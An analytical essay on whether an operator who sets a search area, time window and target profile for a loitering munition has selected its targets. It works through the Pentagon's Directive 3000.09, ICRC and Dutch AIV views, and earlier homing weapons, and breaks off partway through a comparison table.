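# Does Drawing a Search Box for a Drone Count as Selecting Its Targets?

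## What an operator does when setting a search box

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can circle or search an area before diving onto a target. Often a person finds the target through the drone's camera. In other cases the operator marks an area on a map (the search box), sets a period of time (the time window), loads a stored description of the kind of thing to hit (the target profile), and leaves the drone to look for a target. This method predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the US rules, describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon.

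People who agree on every fact about such a mission can still disagree about who selected the targets. This matters in the United States because, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, American weapon categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the weapon is. This section therefore starts with what the operator does and what is left to the machine.

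### From the map to the strike

Suppose an operator draws a box 4 km by 5 km, or 20 square kilometres. The operator chooses the area, perhaps on a commander's orders, based on a reconnaissance report, a road the enemy uses or a hunch. The box excludes everything outside it, provided the drone's navigation is accurate. Jammers disrupt satellite navigation, so some drones work out their position by other means. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a neural network that compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. If the resulting position estimate is off by 300 metres, the area the drone actually searches is off by the same distance.

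The operator next sets the time window, here 30 minutes. Fuel or battery life determines the maximum, but the operator can always choose less. A short window limits how much the scene can change while the drone is searching.

The operator then picks a target profile that engineers have built, so both contribute to the choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that profiles usually include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The profile in this case, "armoured vehicle", describes a kind of object rather than a particular one, and it contains only what a sensor can measure. An armoured ambulance might match it, and so might a vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender. The drone cannot be expected to recognise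 such cases in flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, judged that onboard machine learning could perform tasks it had trained for but could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning.

Launch is a human decision too, but it need not be the last one. The moment that matters more is activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike. Activation may coincide with launch or come well after it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports a ministry's account in which operators fly drones to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. On a mission like that, the operator can still turn back during the flight out. (The account leaves open whether a person has already picked a particular target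 inside the grid, so it is not clear proof of a search-box mission.)

At some point the radio link fails, perhaps because of enemy jamming or a hill. Neither side's planners control exactly when this happens, but those planning the drone's mission can preset its response. The drone that IEEE Spectrum describes can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains satellite navigation. For a search mission, the operator would set it to fly on. If the link held, the operator could watch the search and perhaps call off a strike. In the case considered here, the link does not hold, and from activation onwards nobody can see what the drone sees or send it a command.

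Software then steers the drone along a search pattern that engineers or planners have laid down. Assuming the drone flies at 100 km/h and views a strip of ground 400 metres wide, it covers 20 square kilometres in 30 minutes, which is one pass over the whole box with no time for a second look.

As the drone flies, its software compares the sensor readings with the profile and scores the resemblance. A score above a threshold that people set beforehand counts as a match. Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer armoured vehicles but hit more things that are not armoured vehicles. Nobody has decided which vehicle will cross the threshold first. That depends on where the vehicles are, what smoke or trees hide them, and which corner of the box the drone searches first. The ICRC concludes that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will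 set off a strike, or precisely when and where.

When the drone finds a match, it dives without anyone confirming the target, and the mission ends there because it has one warhead. Whether the machine "decided" to strike is part of the dispute. The ICRC holds that a person always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, but that this person does not choose the particular target.

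If nothing matches, the drone reaches the end of its 30 minutes with a live warhead, and someone must have planned for that too. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces, requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get more input from the operator, and a drone with no radio link can only break off. Depending on the design, it might fly home, ditch in an empty field or destroy itself.

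### Strikes in which a person picks the object or the point

Drones strike in other ways that raise much less argument about selection. The table sets three of them beside the search box.

| Mission | What a person fixes | What the onboard software works out | When a person last has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | The object and the flight path | Little beyond keeping the aircraft stable | Moments before impact |
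| Locked on to a visible target | The object, picked out on a screen | The path to that object | At the lock, or later if the link holds |
| Sent to fixed coordinates | A point on the map | The route to that point | At launch, or later if there is a link |
| Search box, no link | An area, a time window and a target profile | Which matching object to hit, and where and when | At activation |

A pilot who steers the drone all the way to impact can turn it away if a red cross comes into view in the last seconds, but jamming disrupts this kind of mission most.

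Locking on automates the last stretch of a drone's flight. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets a pilot select a target through the drone's camera, after which the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. The company had sold more than 15,000 units to drone manufacturers, according to a Reuters report that The Christian Science Monitor carried in late 2024. Janes, a defence publisher, also describes Ukrainian drones that engage targets an operator has selected beforehand. The software in these drones has to track a moving shape in a shaking picture, but a person saw a particular vehicle and picked it. If the drone loses that vehicle, it has no instruction to find another.

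A drone sent to fixed coordinates doesn't need to look for a target. If the truck at those coordinates has driven off, the drone hits bare ground or whatever has taken the truck's place. The operator chooses the place and accepts uncertainty about what will be there. In a search-box mission, the operator also accepts uncertainty about the place, because the drone may strike anywhere in an area of 20 square kilometres.

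The ICRC makes the same distinction. In its view, a weapon is autonomous if it both selects its targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Of the four missions in the table, only the search box meets the ICRC's definition.

### Why anyone would want a drone to search alone

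The main reason is jamming. Both sides in Ukraine use equipment that breaks the connection between pilot and drone, and TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) reports that drones often go down before they reach their targets as a result. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drones that need constant manual control engage their targets successfully around 10 to 20 percent of the time, and that autonomous navigation raises this to around 70 to 80 percent. These figures are for navigation, not search, and a drone that also has to find its own target has more ways to fail.

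A drone can also get round a jammer by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal, or by locking on to its target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which a Ukrainian drone loses its signal several times on the way to a strike, and suggests that locked-on guidance may be cheaper than cable. But locking on works only if the link lasts long enough for the pilot to see the target and mark it. If the jamming starts 10 km short of the first enemy vehicle, the pilot loses the link before there is a target to mark.

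Search removes that requirement, because the operator can give all the instructions before anyone has a target in view. An article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy makes a similar but broader proposal, that drones carry a machine-readable version of "commander's intent", the statement of goals and key tasks that lets soldiers carry on when they lose touch with headquarters. The article adds that this need not remove the human operator from the process that leads to a lethal strike.

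### One box, two states of knowledge

The mission is the same as before, with a box of 4 km by 5 km, a 30-minute window, the profile "armoured vehicle", and one drone with one warhead. The only difference is what people know when they activate it.

In the first version, the known-group box, reconnaissance saw six tanks inside the area 20 minutes before activation, and the operator drew the box around them. In the second, the expected-area box, nobody had seen a target, and the operator drew the same lines because armoured vehicles seemed likely to pass through, for example at a junction on a supply route.

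The drone has the same instructions in both versions, so it will make the same strike if the same vehicles are in the same places. Any difference between the two missions lies in what the people knew and intended, and in how well the drone's instructions reflect that.

They may not capture it well, even in the known-group box. The box's diagonal is about 6.4 km, and a tank moving at a steady 20 km/h covers about 6.7 km in 20 minutes, so all six tanks could have left before the search begins. The sighting is 50 minutes old by the end of the window. The profile is also broader than the sighting, since reconnaissance saw tanks and the drone is searching for armoured vehicles. If a troop carrier drives in after the tanks have gone, the drone will hit it, even though nobody saw it or had it in mind.

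An article in Just Security describes a very similar problem. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. The article considers it uncertain whether the swarm should have authority to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within its assigned search area.

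An operator who sets an expected-area box is not tracking a particular formation. The box may stay empty for the whole search window, or a column of thirty vehicles may drive through it. If only one vehicle appears, it might be a captured carrier driven by friendly troops.

### What depends on the answer

In the US armed forces, whether drawing a search box counts as selecting targets affects how hard it is to get the drone approved. The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to sign off on most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to sign off again before fielding. A weapon that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected skips this review and goes through ordinary channels. If drawing a box counts as selecting, a search-box drone might skip the senior review too.

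Setting a search box also affects what the user has to know before launch. Someone who sends a drone at one particular tank has to judge a strike on that tank. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. For this box, the user has to assess possible strikes across 20 square kilometres for half an hour, including any farms and roads inside it.

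The ICRC maintains that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. That principle may not be enough to determine who is responsible for a particular unlawful strike. If the swarm in Just Security's scenario broke the law by striking the scattered tanks, it is unclear, according to the article, whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

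Whether public assurances are true also depends on the answer. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. The same report says US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates that American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. If US forces used an AI-guided drone in a search box, the truth of the official's statement would depend partly on who had selected the target.

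There are three main answers. One is that the operator selected the targets by setting the search box, time window and target profile. Another is that the machine selects them, because the operator did not pick out any particular vehicle. The third is that whether this counts as selection matters less than how large the box is, how long the drone may search it, and what else is in it.

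## What the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive counts as selecting a target

American rules are fairly clear about one of the two boxes in the worked example but not the other. If nobody has picked out a particular vehicle or group of vehicles, the weapon selects the target, however carefully the operator drew the box. If somebody has, the operator may count as having selected it, depending on how likely the drone is to hit something else.

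The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest revision to January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but no new text seems to have come out by early December, so this section relies on the 2023 version. It has no rule specifically about search boxes, so the answer has to come from a few glossary definitions and one paragraph of policy.

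### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" without further action from an operator. The category includes what the department calls operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. So a drone that would strike unless somebody stopped it is still an autonomous weapon, even if an operator is watching it and can abort the strike. Restoring the radio link in the worked example would not change the drone's category unless the operator also had to choose the target.

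A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select, the weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the final approach.

The first definition depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do, so a drone could fit both if its software could pick targets but its users only ever sent it after targets they had picked themselves. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each strike.

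The department deals with the overlap by looking at modes of operation. If users intend a weapon to work autonomously in even one mode, it does not qualify for the easier approval route open to semi-autonomous weapons. The category of a search-box drone therefore depends on whether its users intend an operator to select the targets, which can't be determined by inspecting the hardware.

### What the glossary means by selection

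The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" distinguish selection from identifying *potential* targets, which the department lets semi-autonomous weapons do. A drone that puts a yellow square around a tank on the operator's screen has identified a potential target. If it then dives on the tank without the operator's approval, it has identified the tank for engagement.

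The 2012 directive defined selection slightly differently, as the "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged". This wording seems to give a little more support to the view that the operator selects the targets, because an operator who orders a strike on any armoured vehicle in the box has arguably determined that whatever turns up is to be engaged, without having identified anything. But the difference is probably too small to matter much. Both versions require an individual target or a specific group, and Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, described the 2023 revision to reporters as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

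A more important addition is the definition of a specific target group, a term the 2012 version used but did not define. The Department of Defense now defines it as a "discrete group of potential targets" and gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. The definition excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank.

Under this definition, giving a drone a target profile does not count as selecting a target. "Armoured vehicle" is a general class. Narrowing the profile to one model, such as the T-72, would make the drone more discriminating, but the profile would still specify a type rather than a group. Just Security is too cautious in saying that the department's examples could suggest "any armored vehicle" is excluded, because the definition excludes general classes outright.

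Only the operator's lines on the map hold together the "armoured vehicles inside these 20 square kilometres during these 30 minutes", whereas a flotilla is a group before anyone draws a search box. A vehicle joins by driving across a boundary its crew can't see, and leaves by driving out again. This weakens the argument that the area and time limits turn the class "armoured vehicle" into a group because a definite number of vehicles fall within them at any given moment.

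That is a reasonable reading of "discrete", though not the only possible one. Two other parts of the directive help to decide the matter.

### Homing munitions and the seeker basket

Crews fire some missiles before the missiles' sensors have detected anything. A crew might fire an anti-ship missile towards where it expects a ship to be, and the missile's sensor switches on only near the end of the flight. The area the sensor can scan at that point is called the seeker basket. If a second ship has entered the basket, the missile may home in on that ship instead.

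The Department of Defense counts these munitions as semi-autonomous as long as they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the basket holds only targets an operator has selected. The clause is almost identical in the 2012 version.

This passage of the directive gives the most support to the view that drawing a box is selecting. Under it, a weapon can fly out of contact, look over an area and home in on what it finds there without counting as autonomous. It also leaves room for mistakes, because maximising a probability doesn't guarantee anything and the department sets no minimum.

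But in this clause the operator has already selected a ship, and the crew aims and times the shot so that the basket falls on it. The area is a means of carrying out that choice. An operator who draws a box over an empty road junction has made no earlier choice of target.

The clause also refers to a single moment, "when the seeker activates", but the drone in the worked example keeps its sensor on for up to half an hour. It views a strip 400 metres wide, and if its field of view is about as long as it is wide, it sees 0.16 square kilometres at a time, less than 1 percent of the box. Calling the whole box one large basket that the drone views in about 125 pieces stretches the wording a good deal. That reading would also require the users to do what they could to keep unselected targets out of all 20 square kilometres for the full 30 minutes, which is much harder than keeping them out of one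 patch of sea for a few seconds.

### Why a box is not enough by itself

The other helpful passage is paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), which requires engagements to stay within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. The 2012 version included the time limit but not the area limit.

The paragraph covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego reads it the same way in his June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which lists being "geographically delimited in use" among the things the directive ensures for both kinds of weapon (Gallego, 2026).

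If setting a box and a time window were enough to make the operator the one who selects the targets, every autonomous weapon that complied with the paragraph would be semi-autonomous, because they would all operate within limits of area and time. Adding the target profile doesn't change this, because any weapon that finds its own targets needs some description of them. The department assumes as much, since it requires a new review when an autonomous weapon's "intended target sets" change substantially.

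The Pentagon evidently thinks that a weapon can operate inside a bounded area and still select its own targets. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons must verify, among other things, that each weapon will complete its engagements within a suitable area and time. If setting that area counted as selecting the targets, the only autonomous weapons would be ones that broke the rules, and the officials would have nothing they could approve.

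Shrinking a search box helps isolate a group of targets that someone has already picked out, but it doesn't create a group where nobody has picked one out. The paragraph is loosely worded, since an area "consistent with" the commander's intentions might be a whole sea, and a tight box might do what a loose one can't. If five tanks stand in a fenced yard and the operator draws the box along the fence, the box does pick out those five tanks, but only because the operator knows about them. If the box at the road junction is shrunk to the size of that yard and nobody knows of anything inside it, there is still no individual target or group.

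Under the directive, drawing a search box does not by itself make a weapon semi-autonomous, but it can be part of how an operator selects targets.

### The two boxes under the 2023 wording

In the known-group box, reconnaissance saw six tanks and the operator drew the box around them. This closely matches the Department of Defense's example of a particular formation of enemy tanks. It doesn't matter that the operator doesn't know which of the six the drone will hit, because the department allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise among selected targets and to choose when to fire. People often object to such missions because nobody chose the specific tank that was hit, but under the directive this objection fails if somebody selected the group.

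It does matter whether the drone will attack only the six tanks. Its profile covers more than tanks, and by the time the drone is activated, tanks moving at up to 20 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres, seven times the size of the box. They are probably still inside the box if they had parked for the night, but they may all have left it if they were on the road.

The operator could do a good deal to improve this:

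- have someone watch the tanks until activation, so that the drone reaches them within, say, three minutes of the last sighting (which cuts the 140 square kilometres to about 3)
- draw a box to match, and shorten the time window
- load a profile for tanks only
- wait until no other armour is nearby

An operator who did all this would have a decent claim to be using a semi-autonomous weapon, comparable to a homing missile. The known-group box as it stands probably falls short, because its profile is broad and the sighting is 50 minutes old by the end. No one can be more certain than that, since the department has never published a figure for how sure the operator needs to be.

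The expected-area box is easier to classify. The operator has specified only a kind of vehicle and a place where one might turn up, not a particular vehicle or formation. The drone selects the target because it identifies the vehicle, so it is an autonomous weapon.

A strike resulting from this box is not necessarily an "unintended engagement", which the department defines as the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend as a target. This operator intended the drone to hit enemy armoured vehicles. Under the directive, then, a person can intend a strike on a class of targets without having selected any target.

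The case is harder to classify when nobody has seen the group, because the glossary doesn't require a sighting. Suppose the operator has an intercepted order sending a particular tank company through the junction at noon. That company is a particular formation even though no scout has seen it, and an operator who sets the box for noon has a better claim to have selected it than one who knows only that the road is busy. The definition requires the operator to have a particular group in mind, and operators usually learn of one through a sighting.

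### The formation that scatters

In Just Security, Noah Tan describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm on a known-group mission against a tank formation, but the formation has broken up by the time the swarm arrives. Tan accepts that the formation would seem to qualify as a specific target group when the swarm launches. Once the tanks are hiding separately in woods and behind barns, however, they may no longer be a group. Tan thinks that sending the swarm after single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection.

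Whether the tanks are still selected targets after their formation breaks up depends partly on what the commander selected. If it was the formation, the selection no longer applies, but if it was the tanks in it, each one is still a selected target wherever it has driven. The directive's glossary supports both readings, because a "discrete group of potential targets" sounds like a set of tanks, while "a particular formation" sounds like an arrangement of them.

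Even on the reading that favours the brigade, the drones have to tell a tank that belonged to the formation from one that didn't, and they can't do that with a profile that describes tanks in general. Unless something has tracked each vehicle since the sighting, or there is good reason to think no other tanks are in the area, the swarm is now searching for a type of target within a boundary. This makes the case the same as the expected-area box, whatever the commander intended at launch.

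The commander can settle much of this beforehand. Besides time and area, paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) includes other "environmental and operational constraints" that match the commander's and operator's intentions. An order to strike only while the tanks are together would be such a constraint. Drones that found the tanks scattered would then have to request new instructions or, if jamming had cut the link, abort the attack. Tan proposes that the Pentagon write a fuller definition, since the present one does not make clear how tightly bounded a group has to be.

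### A 2012 rule about lost communications

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive had a rule that bears directly on jamming. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if their communications failed or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The 2023 version drops that sentence, but the change is smaller than it looks. The 2012 rule against drones choosing targets once jammed was a condition for using the easier approval route, not a flat ban, so a weapon that failed it could still go to senior officials for approval. Under the 2023 wording, if users intend a drone to start searching for its own targets when the link drops, it has an autonomous mode and therefore still needs the senior review.

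The 2023 directive drops a specific duty that the 2012 version placed on designers. That duty concerned what the weapon would do, whereas the exemption in the new text concerns what people intend. A software fault could make a drone hunt on its own after losing its signal, even though nobody intended it to. The 2012 rule addressed this case explicitly. The 2023 directive leaves it to general requirements to test weapons realistically and to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which is defined to include the effects of jamming and degraded communications.

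In the worked example, the drone loses its link and searches the expected-area box for a vehicle that no operator has selected. It therefore does not qualify for the easier route under either the 2012 version of the directive or the current one.

### The senior review and who can skip it

In practice, all this affects the senior review. The Department of Defense requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the weapon's way of selecting and engaging targets takes account of the risk to things that are not targets. A second review takes place before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officials then verify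 that tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does something unintended.

A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode avoids both rounds. It still has to pass testing and a legal review, and its operators still need training.

The directive includes a flow chart for working out which weapons need the review. The table below shows how it applies to two drones. Users intend the first only for missions against known groups, with precautions tight enough for the drone to count as semi-autonomous. They intend the second for expected-area boxes as well. "Materiel" means equipment, not people.

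| Question in the flow chart | Known groups only | Expected-area boxes too |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is its only intended use semi-autonomous? | Yes | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations by attacking materiel? | Does not arise | No, it is for attack |
| Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels by attacking materiel? | Does not arise | No, for the same reason |
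| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | Does not arise | No, it has a warhead |
| Result | Ordinary approval | Senior review |

If the reviewers turn the second drone down, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it.

The two columns might describe identical aircraft. The Pentagon approves weapon systems and their intended uses, not single missions, so one intended use with expected-area boxes is enough to send the whole system to senior review, even if operators draw such boxes once a year. But the answer to the first question depends heavily on which uses count as "intended", and a programme office in a hurry has a reason to describe its drone as semi-autonomous and to leave searches of empty road junctions out of the paperwork.

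The directive has some protection against this. Acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and combatant commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. A working group can also advise whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks. None of this physically stops an operator in the field from taking a drone approved for known groups and spending a minute or two on a tablet drawing a box where nobody has seen anything.

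The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version explicitly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

### No human in the loop required

The Department of Defense requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people believe it also requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike, but it doesn't, and the phrase appears in neither version of the directive. The directive has a category for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input, and a procedure for approving them, which suggests that they are not banned. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not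 prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The department has never defined "appropriate levels". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting where the weapon operates. The directive suggests that people may exercise this judgment before launch. Reviewers check, before development, that a weapon's design allows for human judgment in its "planning and employment processes", and planning happens before launch. An operator who chooses the area, keeps the time window short and checks the map for farms is exercising this kind of judgment, and could satisfy the standard without having selected a target.

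Under the directive, an operator can exercise judgment in drawing a search box without selecting the target. The two sides in the argument over search boxes most often talk past each other on this point. One side concludes that the operator selected the target because so much thought went into the box, while the other concludes that no human judgment was involved because the operator never picked a vehicle.

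This also doesn't mean that American forces have such weapons in the field. Just Security knows of no reports that they have deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no direct Pentagon statement that they haven't. Its article suggests that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise such deployments. The directive's wording supports only the weaker claim that nobody may field such a weapon without senior approval or a waiver.

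A bill approved by a Senate panel would define what human judgment requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The drone in the worked example could keep the records, but it probably couldn't meet the other two requirements without its radio link. If it couldn't, the bill would rule out the jammed search mission, however well the operator had planned it.

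### The update that Trump ordered

These definitions may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the Secretary of War, as his administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon may have missed it, or may have finished an update without publishing it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so part of the new policy could stay secret even if the Pentagon publishes an update.

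Trump gave no instructions on what should count as selecting a target, and his broader aims could push the update in either direction. He wants agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and a double round of senior approvals is an obvious candidate. But he also wants AI systems to be controllable. The White House defines that as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed, and nobody can do either with a jammed drone in the middle of its search.

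Gallego worries about the first possibility. In his letter, he asks Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends broadening the definition to include the software that combines sensor feeds and decides what to strike, as well as the drone that carries the warhead. That change would matter for search boxes if software began to propose where to draw them, because a person might then only be approving the software's suggestion.

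Meanwhile the Pentagon is building a command to use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command, which will cover drones and other unmanned systems, should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. If the old definitions are still in force by then, its operators will need senior approval for any drone they want to send into an expected-area box. If a new text does not stop a general class of targets from counting as a specific target group, a programme office could argue that an operator has selected "armoured vehicles in this box" as a group, and that the drone needs no senior review.

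## The case that the operator has selected the targets

People who say that the operator has selected the targets use "select" more broadly than the Pentagon does. Under its directive, the operator of the expected-area box has selected nothing, because nobody identified a particular vehicle or group. But a commander might order a submarine to sink any warship that enters a strait this week. The commander hasn't seen the ships and couldn't name them, but has fixed the place, the period and the kind of ship, so it seems natural to say that the commander chose to sink whichever ships fit. On this view, an operator who sets a search box, a time window and a target profile has chosen the targets in the same way, and the drone only carries out the choice.

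The plainest statement of the view is in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a report by a committee of international lawyers and the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the Dutch government and parliament. The report covers weapons that search a programmed area for a programmed time, such as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone. It points out that people decide the type of target, the time and the area, and that these decisions heavily influence whether an attack is effective and lawful. It concludes that "the weapon does not make any decisions", because it follows rules that people defined and reacts to signals from its sensors.

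### Choosing by description

Drawing a search box for a drone is much like writing a will. Somebody who leaves a house to "my eldest grandchild living at my death" has chosen an heir, even if the grandchild hasn't been born yet. The executor may need months to find out who the grandchild is, but nobody thinks the executor chose the heir. The drone is in the executor's position, since it identifies which vehicle fits the operator's description.

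A drone has less freedom than a human subordinate. A submarine captain with orders to sink warships can see that one of them is surrendering and hold fire, but a drone that compares sensor readings with a threshold can't. The less discretion a subordinate has, the easier it is to trace the choice back to whoever gave the order, so the drone's lack of discretion supports the case that the operator selected the targets.

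But the comparison with the will works because only one person can be the eldest grandchild. If the will had said "one of my grandchildren", somebody would still have had to choose. In the worked example, the number of vehicles that fit the operator's description depends on the traffic. A single troop carrier driving through the box would be the only match, but if a column of thirty drove through, all thirty would match, and the description would not determine which one the drone hits with its single warhead.

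Defenders of the view can fix this by narrowing the description to "the first armoured vehicle that the drone detects on its search pattern", which fits at most one vehicle. The operator may never have put it in those words, but launched the drone knowing that it would work that way.

A harder problem is that the operator and the drone use different descriptions of the target. The operator wants to hit an enemy armoured vehicle, but the drone dives on anything whose sensor reading scores above the threshold. AIV itself gives the example of a weapon that looks for vehicles by their heat and shape and attacks a school bus. If the operator chose "whatever scores above the threshold", then the operator chose the bus, which is hard to believe. If the operator chose "enemy armoured vehicles", the drone still has to determine whether the object in view is one, because nothing else is there to do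 it.

The best answer is probably that hitting the bus is a mistake, not a choice. An executor who hands the house to an impostor has misapplied the will, not picked a new heir. Likewise, a drone that hits a bus has misapplied the operator's description without changing the operator's choice. That seems right about the bus, but it means the drone's job includes working out what fits the description, which is more than "only carries out the choice" suggests.

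AIV says that the weapon makes no decisions, but shortly before that, in the same paragraph, it says that a deployed weapon "decides which specific target" to select and engage. Its formal definition also describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria. AIV's statements are compatible if people choose the kind of target and the weapon then calculates which object of that kind to hit. That division of labour doesn't settle the dispute, which is over which of the two steps counts as "selection".

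The phrase "human-defined rules" also fits the Harpy better than newer drones. Engineers who train a neural network to recognise tanks choose the training pictures and the tests, but nobody writes down the rule that separates a tank from a tractor. The engineers freeze the network before launch, so people have fixed the rule even if they can't state it, and that may be enough for the argument. AIV draws the line at weapons that change their rules as they learn. It says people lose meaningful control over a weapon once they can't predict how it will behave.

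### Weapons that already choose among targets

The next argument is that armed forces have used weapons in this way for decades without saying that the weapon chose its victims. Robert Work, deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, collects the American examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His earliest case is the Fido torpedo of 1943, which was dropped from aircraft and homed in on the sound of German submarines. In his view, American forces decided long ago that a weapon may pick and hit the target on their behalf in the last stage of an attack.

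His most useful examples for this argument are two-stage munitions. A person selects a concentrated group of targets, and a carrier flies there and releases several smaller weapons, called submunitions. Each submunition finds and attacks one member of the group. The CBU-105, a bomb American aircraft used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 submunitions called skeets, which use laser and infrared sensors to find armoured vehicles. The aircrew choose a column of tanks to attack, but nobody chooses which tank each skeet hits.

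Work classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, which is enough under the Pentagon's directive. AIV lists sensor-fuzed weapons, the family that includes the CBU-105, beside the Harpy as weapons that leave the human "out of the loop". The two agree on how a skeet works, but AIV's test is whether a person picked the individual vehicle and could still call off the attack.

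Some artillery shells also search for their targets. BONUS, a Swedish and French shell, and SMArt 155, a German one, each carry two submunitions to a point above the target area. The submunitions spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground. If one detects an armoured vehicle, it fires a slug of metal at it. The gunners have usually received a report of vehicles in that spot before they fire.

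The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, searched far more widely. A crew would fire it towards an enemy ship's estimated position. If the missile found no ship there, it would fly a search pattern, using its radar to cover everywhere the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. If the missile took 20 minutes to arrive and the ship could make 30 knots, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,000 square kilometres, over fifty times the area of the box in the worked example.

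Anti-radar weapons home in on signals from enemy radars. Aircrew can fire HARM, an American missile, at a radar they have detected or towards a place where they expect one to switch on. HARM is fast and can't stay in an area waiting for a signal, but the Harpy can fly a search pattern over a designated area until it detects a radar that matches its criteria.

The table compares these weapons with the worked example. It also includes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers.

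| Weapon | What people chose beforehand | Area searched | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU-105 | A group of vehicles | 0.06 to 0.07 square km | Seconds |
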